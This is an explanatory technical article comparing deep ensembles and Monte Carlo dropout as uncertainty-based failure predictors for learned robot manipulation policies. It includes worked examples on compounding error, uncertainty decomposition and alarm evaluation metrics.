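# Predicting failures of learned robot manipulation policies from model uncertainty: deep ensembles compared with Monte Carlo dropout

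## How learned manipulation policies fail and what an early warning must do

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by a robot arm or hand, such as picking up a part, folding a towel, or pushing a peg into a hole. Engineers long wrote the rules for these motions by hand. Many now train a policy instead, which is a function (in practice a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to its next action or actions. A learned policy can perform tasks that nobody knows how to program. But it returns an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the action alone doesn't show whether it is a good one. Failure prediction therefore runs a second computation alongside the policy to produce a failure score, a number meant to be higher when failure is more likely. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or calls a person.

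Many failure scores are meant to measure model uncertainty, and deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are two especially common ways to do this. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and its score is how much their outputs disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a single network many times, switching off randomly chosen units on each pass, and uses the spread of the outputs as the score. An ensemble requires several training runs and dropout only one, so an ensemble has to give noticeably better warnings to justify the extra training.

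### How a policy learns and acts

Most manipulation policies learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task, often a few hundred times, while a computer records pairs of observations (camera images, joint positions) and actions. Behaviour cloning then uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the recorded action from the observation. Other policies learn by self-supervision in simulation. A simulated robot tries a grasp, the simulator checks whether the object left the table, and the result becomes the training label. This method needs no demonstrator, but the simulated world may differ from the real one.

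In use, the policy runs in a closed loop. The cameras capture an image, the policy outputs an action, the arm moves, and the cameras capture the changed scene. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to success or failure.

The simplest design is a regression policy, which outputs a single best guess at the action. It fails when the demonstrations contain two good ways of doing the same thing. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a test in which the robot has to push a T-shaped block and can go round it to the left or to the right. A network that minimises squared error over both kinds of demonstration averages them and heads for the middle, which no demonstrator chose. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes such averaging as a source of unsafe behaviour in cloned policies.

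The diffusion policy of Chi and colleagues avoids the problem by starting from random noise and removing it over several steps, each of which depends on the current camera image. One starting point leads to a left-hand path and another to a right-hand path. Flow matching achieves a similar result differently. The network learns a velocity field, and the policy moves random noise along it step by step to produce an action. With either method, repeated sampling from the same image can yield different actions.

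These policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute part of it before they process a new image. They can go half a second to a second without processing one, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). A failure score computed from the policy's outputs can therefore change only when the policy produces a new chunk.

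The largest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text. The field has largely settled on flow matching to generate the actions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026).

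### Why small errors grow

A cloned policy trains on the states that the expert visited, but in use it visits the states that its own actions produce. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, in a task of T steps. If the errors stayed independent, their expected number would be Tε. However, a first slip can come at any of the T steps, and after it the robot may face scenes absent from the demonstrations and, at worst, err at every step that remains. Hence the bound that appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

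expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

With a 1% error rate and 20 steps, independent errors would add up to 0.2 mistakes. The bound allows 4, and in some problems the excess grows with the square of the number of steps.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learned policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for every state it reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged data. The excess cost then grows roughly in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from a single wrong action within a few steps. That condition fails when, for example, the robot drops a glass. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert at will.

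The worst case is worse when actions are continuous, as joint angles and gripper positions are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy in use can exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. In their simulations, plain regression drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and action chunking improved on that.

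These are worst cases, and more data makes them less severe. Zeng and colleagues trained policies to pick up a simulated table leg and screw it into a table top. With 100 demonstrations, compounding error strongly affected how many actions the robot should execute before processing a new image. With 200 or more, its effect was secondary.

More demonstrations of the same scene help little, though, when the scene itself changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in use and those in its training data, and researchers call situations that differ in this way out-of-distribution. The policy then faces unfamiliar inputs from the start of the rollout, instead of only after its errors have compounded, and its first mistakes take it further from the training data.

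Some changes in conditions reduce a policy's success rate far more than others. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), rotating the camera by 15° cut the success rate of π0, a VLA trained from a single viewpoint, from about 65.3% to 6.3%. LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark, alters familiar tasks in seven ways: camera pose, the robot's starting position, wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that camera changes in this benchmark have cut VLAs' success rates from over 90% to below 30%. But in the comparison in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the success rate of π0.5, a successor of π0, fell by only 0.8 points when the lighting changed, and by 10.2 points with sensor noise.

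Changes to the instruction also affect policies unevenly. In tests with two-armed robots in *Colosseum V2* (2026), π0.5 lost 63.6% of its normal success rate when the experimenters paraphrased the instruction and 91.2% when they replaced it with random English words. ACT, another policy that learns from demonstrations, lost almost nothing under any of the language changes, probably because it ignores the instruction.

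### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more relevant training data would reduce it. A policy trained only on mugs has this kind of uncertainty when it must lift a colander, because nothing in its data determines where the gripper should go. A few dozen colander demonstrations would resolve the uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. For example, a robot may be able to grasp a mug equally well by the handle or the rim. If half the demonstrators used each grasp, a well-trained policy should also split its actions about evenly, and a thousand more such demonstrations would not change the split.

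A failure score that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can raise an alarm over the mug, where nothing is wrong. For this reason, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the variance of a generative policy's actions is a poor indicator of failure. A robot that may pick up any of three objects produces widely scattered actions even in successful rollouts. The paper's monitor, FIPER, therefore measures how sharply the sampled actions cluster around distinct options. Ensembles and dropout target epistemic uncertainty more directly, by varying the network.

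### Four questions behind one alarm

Research on failure prediction often runs together four questions:

- Is the input unfamiliar?
- Is the policy uncertain?
- Will the task fail?
- Would help change the outcome?

A policy can succeed on an unfamiliar input. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a two-armed robot to clean up a spill with white and gray towels and then gave it a green one. The robot usually failed, but in some rollouts it cleaned up the spill. In those rollouts, an alarm triggered by the towel's unfamiliar colour would have wrongly predicted failure.

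A policy can also fail when the objects and setting are familiar. In the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues watched robots hover over the leg and repeat approach movements that the demonstrators had made, without closing the gripper, until time ran out. Each movement was reasonable on its own, but the policy received only the last two camera frames, so it had no record of how long the robot had been hovering. A generative policy can also sample a poor action by chance in a scene it normally handles, which Xu and colleagues list as a separate cause of failure.

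Uncertainty also does not track failure exactly. The policy facing the mug is uncertain but succeeds. Large policies in unfamiliar scenes tend to execute erratic actions with confidence, a problem that Römer and colleagues stress in their 2026 paper. FIPER raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the actions are widely scattered. This helps avoid false alarms in the green towel and mug cases, but it may miss failures when a policy is confidently wrong.

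Whether a failing rollout can be rescued depends on the kind of help the policy gets. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 failed rollouts of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus. It saved the full simulator state every few steps, then returned to those states after a failure and tried alternatives from each. In 14 rollouts, the same policy, continuing with small random disturbances, had an estimated chance of success of at least one half from at least one saved state. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases what it holds if necessary and retracts before the policy resumes, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response reached that chance from any saved state.

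So neither response could have prevented about half of these failures, however early the alarm. A person or a better recovery routine might have prevented more of them. Intervening can also make things worse. When the experimenters weakened the policy with noise, the same script lowered the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. *PREFAIL* (2026) presents a dataset that marks, for each risky lift-and-place motion, the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the failure.

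### Measuring a warning

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a rollout's failure score exceeds 0.5. An experimenter runs a policy 15 times and lets every rollout finish, even after an alarm. Five rollouts fail, with highest scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Ten succeed, with highest scores of 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout fails | 4 hits | 1 miss |
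| Rollout succeeds | 3 false alarms | 7 correct silences |

The miss rate is the share of failing rollouts that triggered no alarm, here 1 in 5, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of rollouts that triggered an alarm among those that would have succeeded without intervention, here 3 in 10, or 30%. This differs from the share of alarms that are false, which is 3 in 7. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an alarm is not false just because an intervention then prevented the failure, which is why the experimenter in the example lets every rollout finish.

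Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, here (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. When failures are rare, a monitor can score high on plain accuracy without ever raising an alarm. Such a monitor would be right about 10 of the 15 rollouts, or 67%, but its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the level of chance.

All these numbers depend on the threshold, which experimenters can set by conformal prediction, using past successful rollouts to limit false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. The example's 5 failures and 10 successes form 50 pairs. The failures outscore 10, 10, 9, 8 and 5 successes, 42 in all, so the AUROC is 0.84, compared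 with 0.5 for chance.

None of this accounts for when the alarm comes. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the failure it warns of. Suppose each rollout can last up to 20 seconds, the alarms for the four hits come at 4, 6, 10 and 12 seconds, and the robot drops the object at 10, 9, 11 and 10 seconds, respectively. The lead times are 6, 3, 1 and −2 seconds, with a mean of 2 seconds. The last alarm came after the drop but still counts as a hit in the table. The missed failure has no lead time and is left out of the mean, so a monitor that catches only the easy cases can have a misleadingly high one.

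The failure event also needs a definition. For one real-robot task in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 8 of 11 failures a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, but the operator may not have stopped it at the moment it went wrong. Some datasets record only that a rollout failed, not when. *ReAP* (2026) trains its monitor from such labels, using a target risk that rises linearly from zero at the start of a failed rollout to one at its end.

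If an evaluation ignores how early an alarm comes, a monitor can score well just by waiting. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested a monitor that used only a clock, raising an alarm once a rollout had run long enough. On the T-block pushing task it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER, because successful rollouts stopped at success while every failed one ran to the time limit.

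Römer and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in the FIPER paper and proposed timestep-wise accuracy, which credits each hit with one minus the fraction of the maximum time that had passed when the alarm came. In the example, the hits earn 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing their sum by the five failures gives 0.48, and averaging that with the 0.7 for successes gives 0.59. By this measure, the clock scored 0.525 on the pushing task and no longer beat FIPER, which scored 0.554.

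The opposite extreme is a monitor that calls for help at the first step of every rollout. It catches every failure, and no monitor could raise an alarm earlier. But it also interrupts all ten successes, so its balanced accuracy, timestep-wise accuracy and AUROC (every success-failure pair is tied) are all 0.5. The alarm doesn't help the person on call tell failures from successes, and the robot never finishes a task alone.

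Much milder overcaution can still waste more time than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the break-even false alarm rate, above which needless resets take more time than the alarms save, for two VLAs that failed in 11% to 14% of rollouts. They assumed that a reset takes as long as ten typical successful rollouts. Even for an ideal detector that flagged every failure at the first step, the break-even rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220. Because alarms that late save little time, its break-even rate was about 1%, well below its actual false alarm rate of 7.25%.

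## What ensemble disagreement and dropout variance measure

A trained policy has one set of weights, but many other sets would have fitted the same demonstrations about as well. These alternatives produce nearly the same action in familiar scenes but can differ widely in unfamiliar ones, where the demonstrations don't determine the action. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both sample a few alternatives and measure how much their actions differ. Most of the debate over the two methods is about how different the sampled alternatives are.

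### Splitting the variance of an action

Bayesian statistics gives this idea an exact form. Write o for the observation, a for the action, D for the demonstrations and θ for the network's weights. The posterior p(θ | D) assigns a probability to each setting of the weights in the light of the demonstrations. Averaging the predictions over it gives the posterior predictive distribution:

p(a | o, D) = ∫ p(a | o, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

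Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so researchers usually sample several weight settings and average their predictions, as Römer and colleagues do in their 2026 paper. Ensembles and dropout are two ways of sampling these settings.

By the law of total variance, the variance of the action splits into two terms:

Var(a | o, D) = E_θ[Var(a | o, θ)] + Var_θ(E[a | o, θ])

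The first term, the variance within each model averaged over the models, captures aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of the models' mean actions, captures epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) uses this split to find the data points most worth adding to a training set.

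Suppose the gripper could go 3 cm to the left or right of the centre of the mug or the colander. For the mug, every model gives each side a probability of one half, so each model has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9 cm². The average variance within models is therefore 9 cm², and the variance of their means is 0. For the colander, half the models put all their probability on the left and half put it all on the right, so the first term is 0 and the second is 9 cm². The total variance is the same for both objects, and only the second term distinguishes a harmless choice from missing data.

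Variance is a crude summary when actions cluster around several options. The same split exists for entropy, H, which measures how spread out a distribution is whatever its shape:

I(a; θ | o, D) = H[p(a | o, D)] − E_θ[H[p(a | o, θ)]]

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the action and the weights, or how much one would learn about the action by finding out which weights are right. For the mug, the total entropy and the average entropy within a model are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the colander, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The mutual information also equals the average divergence of each model's distribution from the pooled distribution. Römer and colleagues use this form to derive velocity-field disagreement, a score for flow-matching policies.

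A regression policy outputs one action instead of a distribution, so the first term is missing and only the disagreement between models remains. For the mug, every network averages the two options, as with the T-shaped block, so they all output nearly the same bad action and the epistemic score is close to zero.

### Disagreement in a deep ensemble

The method dates from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which presented it as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. The recipe in its common form is short:

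1. Create M copies of a network and give each its own random initial weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the whole dataset, in its own random order.
3. In use, pass the same observation through every copy. The average of the outputs is the action, and their spread is the score.

Most of the diversity comes from the random initial weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. Each made the trained networks differ, but the initial weights had the larger effect. The order of the data mattered more at high learning rates. Older kinds of ensemble also trained each member on a different random sample of the data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) notes that this almost always helps small models but can harm deep ensembles.

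For positions, the score is the mean squared distance from the average prediction. If member m predicts a displacement x_m and x̄ is the average over the members, then

u_pos = (1/M) Σ ‖x_m − x̄‖²

Suppose five members each predict how far the gripper should move sideways and forwards, in millimetres.

| Member | Familiar input (mug) | Unfamiliar input (colander) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (20, 5) | (20, 5) |
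| 2 | (21, 4) | (8, −3) |
| 3 | (19, 5) | (25, 14) |
| 4 | (20, 6) | (12, 10) |
| 5 | (20, 5) | (10, −1) |
| Average | (20, 5) | (15, 5) |
| u_pos | 0.8 mm² | 82.8 mm² |

For the mug, the squared distances from the average are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. For the colander, they are 25, 113, 181, 34 and 61. The colander's score is about a hundred times higher, although the average displacement differs by only 5 mm. The first member's prediction is the same for both objects, so an observer who saw only that prediction would have no warning.

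Orientations need a different formula, because angles wrap around. Suppose five members turn the gripper about a vertical axis by 175°, 178°, 180°, −178° and −175°. These are nearly the same rotation, but the plain average of the numbers is 36°. The remedy is to measure the geodesic distance between two rotations, which is the smallest angle that turns one into the other. For rotation matrices R₁ and R₂ it is

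d(R₁, R₂) = arccos((trace(R₁ᵀR₂) − 1) / 2)

The mean rotation R̄ is the rotation with the smallest sum of squared distances to the members' rotations, and the score is the average distance to it:

u_rot = (1/M) Σ d(R_m, R̄)

In the example, the mean rotation is 180°, the distances are 5°, 2°, 0°, 2° and 5°, and the score is 2.8°. Some policies output a displacement and a rotation in one transformation matrix, as the five-model surgical ensemble in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does. The displacement and rotation scores have different units, so a designer has to weight them before adding them, or give each its own threshold.

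Small ensembles can also agree by chance. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) warns that the predictions of five models may coincide far from the training data, which makes an unsupported prediction look certain. If each member picked a side of the colander by an independent coin flip, all five would pick the same side in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6%, and an ensemble of two would agree half the time.

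### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, every unit's output is set to zero with probability p, so the network learns not to rely on any single unit. Dropout is ordinarily turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The network then processes the same input T times, with a new random set of units dropped each time. The mean of the T outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the uncertainty score.

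They justified this with variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute. One picks a simpler family of distributions q(θ) and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the true posterior. In Gal and Ghahramani's family, a random draw starts from a fixed weight matrix and multiplies each column by 0 or 1 at random, which is what dropping a unit does. The quantity to minimise is

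−∫ q(θ) log p(data | θ) dθ + KL(q ‖ prior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Estimating the first term with a single random mask per training example gives the ordinary training loss with dropout switched on. The second term comes out approximately as a penalty on large weights, which most engineers use anyway under the name of weight decay. Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore already fits q to the posterior, and each random mask at test time amounts to a draw from q.

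The Monte Carlo dropout formula for predictive variance adds a constant, representing noise in the data, to the variance of the T forward passes. The constant is the same for every input, so it does not change which inputs look most uncertain.

In one of their tests, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values well beyond the end of the record. With dropout switched off, the network confidently predicted a nonsensical value. Leaving dropout on still gave a nonsensical prediction, but with a wide spread. The width depended heavily on the type of network. For one with a different activation function, they plotted the uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of the usual two.

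By this argument, dropout finds a good member of the family q, but every member of that family could still be a poor approximation of the true posterior.

### What the dropout spread depends on

The simplest case, dropout on a linear last layer, has an exact solution. Let the last layer receive features h_i and multiply them by weights w_i, so that its output without dropout is Σ w_i h_i. With dropout, a variable z_i is 1 if unit i stays (probability 1 − p) and 0 if it drops out. Standard software divides by 1 − p to keep the average output unchanged:

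ỹ = Σ (z_i / (1 − p)) w_i h_i

The variance of z_i is p(1 − p). Dividing z_i by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). Since the software drops units independently, their variances add up:

Var(ỹ) = p/(1 − p) × Σ (w_i h_i)²

Suppose four units contribute 8, 6, 4 and 2 mm to a predicted displacement of 20 mm. The squared contributions sum to 120 mm².

| Dropout rate p | Factor p/(1 − p) | Variance | Standard deviation |
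|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 40 mm² | 6.3 mm |
| 0.5 | 1 | 120 mm² | 11.0 mm |
| 0.75 | 3 | 360 mm² | 19.0 mm |

Changing only the dropout rate can make the variance nine times larger for the same weights and input, so the absolute size of the variance means little until someone compares it with actual errors. In this one-layer case, the change multiplies every input's score by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. In practice, the rate can also change the ranking, because engineers retrain the network for each rate and usually apply dropout to earlier layers too, where its effect is not a simple multiplication.

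The spread also depends on the sum in the formula, which adds the squares of the units' contributions. For a displacement of 20 mm, this sum is 100 mm² if four units contribute 5 mm each, 400 mm² if one unit contributes all 20 mm, and 1,000 mm² if one unit contributes 30 mm and another −10 mm. The spread is therefore large when the output depends on a few strong units or on units whose contributions partly cancel.

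The formula does not include distance from the training data. An unfamiliar image may produce strong, conflicting features, which increases the spread as hoped, or it may barely activate the features the network has learned, which shrinks the spread towards zero. Doubling every feature doubles both the displacement and its standard deviation, so large movements can look more uncertain than small ones only because they are larger.

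### Does the spread shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) argues that the spread of dropout outputs does not necessarily do so. It proves that, at a fixed dropout rate, training on many copies of a dataset gives the same distribution of outputs as training on the original. This is because copying every example leaves the average loss unchanged, so the same weights minimise it.

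The last-layer formula supports them. For given weights and features, it does not include the number of training examples. If d units contribute equally, the standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the output, √(p / ((1 − p)d)). This matches a worked case in their appendix, in which a linear network estimates the mean of a random quantity. With 100 units and p = 0.5, the fraction is 10%, so a displacement of 20 mm would have a standard deviation of 2 mm after either ten or ten thousand demonstrations. If individual demonstrations have a standard deviation of 5 mm, the standard error of their average falls from 1.6 mm to 0.05 mm over the same range.

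The proof holds the weight penalty fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty weakens as the dataset grows. In the linear example, a weaker penalty would increase the spread rather than reduce it, because it allows larger weights.

The objection rests on a proof that copies the whole dataset, but a failure monitor mostly has to compare scenes within one dataset. A scene with 500 demonstrations may well get a smaller spread than one with five, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because the spread depends on the weights and features the network learns from those demonstrations.

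Defenders of dropout accept the point about fixed rates and propose to learn the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, call the fixed rate a degeneracy in how the model represents uncertainty, and say that the rate should fall to zero as the data grow without limit. Before their paper, researchers usually tried several rates and kept the one that did best on held-out data, which means repeated training runs. Concrete dropout instead replaces the on-off mask with a smooth one:

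z = sigmoid((log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant that keeps most values of z close to 0 or 1. Because z now changes smoothly with p, the training algorithm can adjust p along with the weights. The loss contains a term that pulls p towards 0.5. This term's influence is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the dropout rate falls lower when there are more data.

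Gal and colleagues tested this on a noisy straight line with between 10 and 10,000 data points. As the data grew, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the measured epistemic uncertainty fell too. In the last-layer formula, that change in p lowers the factor from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67. A thousand times more data therefore divided the factor by at most four, while it would have divided the variance of an ordinary average by a thousand. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout comes with no guarantee about how fast its estimate improves.

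### One solution or several

The strongest argument for ensembles is the variety of their members. Earlier benchmarks had found that ensembles tend to beat approximate Bayesian networks, especially under distribution shift. To explain this, Fort and colleagues proposed that separate training runs end in different modes, meaning distinct functions that fit the data about equally well, while dropout and similar methods sample variations on one mode.

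They tested this with image classifiers. Two networks trained from different random starts had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on many images. They then applied random dropout masks to a single trained network and mapped the resulting predictions in two dimensions. The masked versions stayed close to the original network and did not overlap with networks from other starts.

Heavier masking makes the versions differ more but also makes them less accurate. At any given accuracy, the independently trained networks disagreed more than the masked versions, and this gap grew with harder datasets and more powerful networks. The researchers also showed photographs of house numbers to classifiers trained on everyday objects. The divergence between independent runs was 0.384, compared with 0.034 to 0.155 for four ways of sampling around a single run, none of which was dropout.

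If this carries over to robots, dropout produces small variations on one way of handling the colander, while an ensemble may contain several ways. Independent training seems essential to that variety. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examined a less resource-intensive kind of ensemble, whose members share most of their weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. In a small digit-recognition network, those members hardly ever disagreed, even on unfamiliar inputs, whereas the members of a true deep ensemble disagreed substantially.

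### When the members agree and are wrong

Variety among the members doesn't guarantee that one of them is right. If the true displacement is x*, the average squared error of the members is

(1/M) Σ ‖x_m − x*‖² = u_pos + ‖x̄ − x*‖²

The score measures the first term on the right but not the second, which is the error the members share. If the correct displacement for the mug in the example had been (35, 5) instead of (20, 5), each member would have been wrong by about 15 mm, but the score would still have been 0.8 mm².

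*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, July 2026) shows how large the missing term can be. Chavare trained networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash, as a fast substitute for physics simulation. A ten-member ensemble and a network with concrete dropout used the same architecture and the same 85 simulated crashes. For five further crashes, Chavare counted how often the simulated displacement fell within two standard deviations of the prediction. For a well-calibrated method, this should happen about 95% of the time.

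| Test crash | Ensemble: mean error | Ensemble: band width | Ensemble: share inside | Dropout: error | Dropout: band width | Dropout: share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.37% | 2.43 mm | 5% | 3.82% | 14.49 mm | 100% |
| 37 | 2.50% | 3.67 mm | 6% | 3.35% | 14.33 mm | 100% |
| 5 | 2.97% | 11.06 mm | 67% | 4.86% | 12.56 mm | 100% |
| 33 | 3.06% | 11.09 mm | 67% | 4.99% | 14.12 mm | 100% |
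| 83 | 3.56% | 10.01 mm | 65% | 5.50% | 15.27 mm | 100% |

The ensemble was more accurate but badly overconfident. Nine of its members had converged to almost the same solution, with the same bias. In the first two crashes, the true displacement lay outside their narrow band nearly all the time. Chavare concludes that only dropout gave a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty.

The table supports a more cautious conclusion about failure scores. A monitor needs high scores where errors are large, and the ensemble's three wide bands belong to the three crashes with its largest errors. The dropout bands are all of similar width, and the narrowest belongs to a crash with an above-average error. But five crashes are a very small sample, and the ensemble's wide bands came mostly from a badly trained tenth member, which also raised the mean errors. Osband's objection would also apply again to the learned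 dropout rates, because the term that regulates them has the same weight in Chavare's loss whatever the dataset's size, so copying the data would leave the rates unchanged.

Other work suggests that ensemble members often produce nearly the same outputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in ensembles of graph networks, which process data about connected objects, even though the members had different weights. Under distribution shift, where errors grew, ensembling improved the fit of the predicted probabilities by less than 3%.

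Ensemble disagreement may become less useful as networks get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) built ensembles whose ten members were themselves averages of up to 64 networks. Averaging cancels differences between networks, so if the networks vary independently, averages of 64 have 1/64 of the variance of single networks. As the groups grew, the mutual information shrank and the AUROC fell. Widening ordinary networks had a similar effect, as if a wide network were already an average of many smaller ones. The largest robot policies are far wider than the networks in these experiments, so the members of their ensembles may disagree too little to be useful.

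Training ensemble members to make more diverse predictions does not reliably solve this problem. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reviewed such methods and found significant gains only for small networks or with extra training data, and none for ensembles of the large networks used in practice. Its own experiments, however, showed that large regression ensembles can benefit, which is relevant here because many policies predict displacements by regression.

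Osband and colleagues also criticise plain ensembles. They fitted small networks to eleven points on a line, ten with the value 0 and the last with the value 5. An ensemble whose members differed only in their random initial weights matched the points and showed almost no uncertainty, even far from the data. Training each member on its own random sample of the points produced uncertainty on the side of the last point but almost none on the other side, where every sampled value was 0. Their remedy adds a second network with fixed random weights to each member and trains only the first, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The members then agree near the data but disagree far from it because their fixed networks differ.

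The spread of an ensemble or of dropout samples can also track aleatoric noise more closely than data density, according to evidence cited in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026). For example, if each ensemble member trains on its own sample of n demonstrations and predicts their average, the variance between members is the variance of the demonstrations divided by n. A scene with 100 demonstrations and a standard deviation of 10 mm then produces as much disagreement as a scene with four demonstrations and a standard deviation of 2 mm (a variance of 1 mm² in both cases), despite having 25 times as much data.

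Scale is the least troublesome of these faults. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments the epistemic uncertainty of deep ensembles rose and fell in the right places but was too small by a very large factor. A threshold based on past rollouts corrects for this automatically. The correction fails if a designer first adds the epistemic and aleatoric parts together, because the larger aleatoric part then dominates the score. Keller and colleagues argue that if the score only has to rank situations, an underestimate does no harm as long as the order is right, though this is not guaranteed.

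### Training, memory and computing time

An ensemble is expensive to train and store, while dropout is expensive to run. Chavare's study gives typical numbers.

| | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | One per member (10) | 1 |
| Stored weights | One set per member (10 × 6.07 million) | One set (6.07 million) |
| Passes per prediction | One per member (10) | One per random mask (50) |

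Chavare's ensemble took about 10 hours to train, compared with 2.6 hours for the dropout network. The gap would be wider on the same hardware, because the ensemble trained on a much faster processor. But choosing a fixed dropout rate often requires a search, with another training run for each rate tried. A policy trained without dropout also needs retraining before Monte Carlo dropout can be applied meaningfully.

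During a rollout, the advantage reverses. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten passes run one after another take 0.2 seconds and fifty take one second, which is as long as some policies run before processing a new image. Both methods can run their passes in parallel on a large enough processor. This is easier with dropout because all its passes share one set of weights, and if only the last layers use dropout, the earlier ones need to run only once. Besides providing a warning, the ensemble's extra computation usually gives a better prediction than a single network would, because the outputs of several networks can be averaged.

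Ensembles take more computation to train and run as the policy gets larger. Keller and colleagues point out that each extra member of an ensemble of vision-language-action models (VLAs) must be separately pre-trained, fine-tuned whenever new demonstrations arrive, and run each time the monitor produces a score. For such policies, researchers have therefore used very small ensembles, as with velocity-field disagreement, or low-rank perturbations of a single policy's weights.

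### A comparison under growing distribution shift

Chavare's test crashes resembled the training data, so they provide little evidence about how either method handles unfamiliar inputs. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on three increasingly severe shifts from the training data. Their network reconstructs fluid velocities from molecular simulations and was trained on the swirling flow behind a cylinder. The test sets were, in order, calmer regions of the same flow, a different flow between two plates, and random noise. The AUROC here measures how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar samples from familiar ones, rather than failures from successes.

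| Test data | Ensemble of six | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Distant regions of the same flow | 0.952 | 0.610 |
| A different flow | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.649 |

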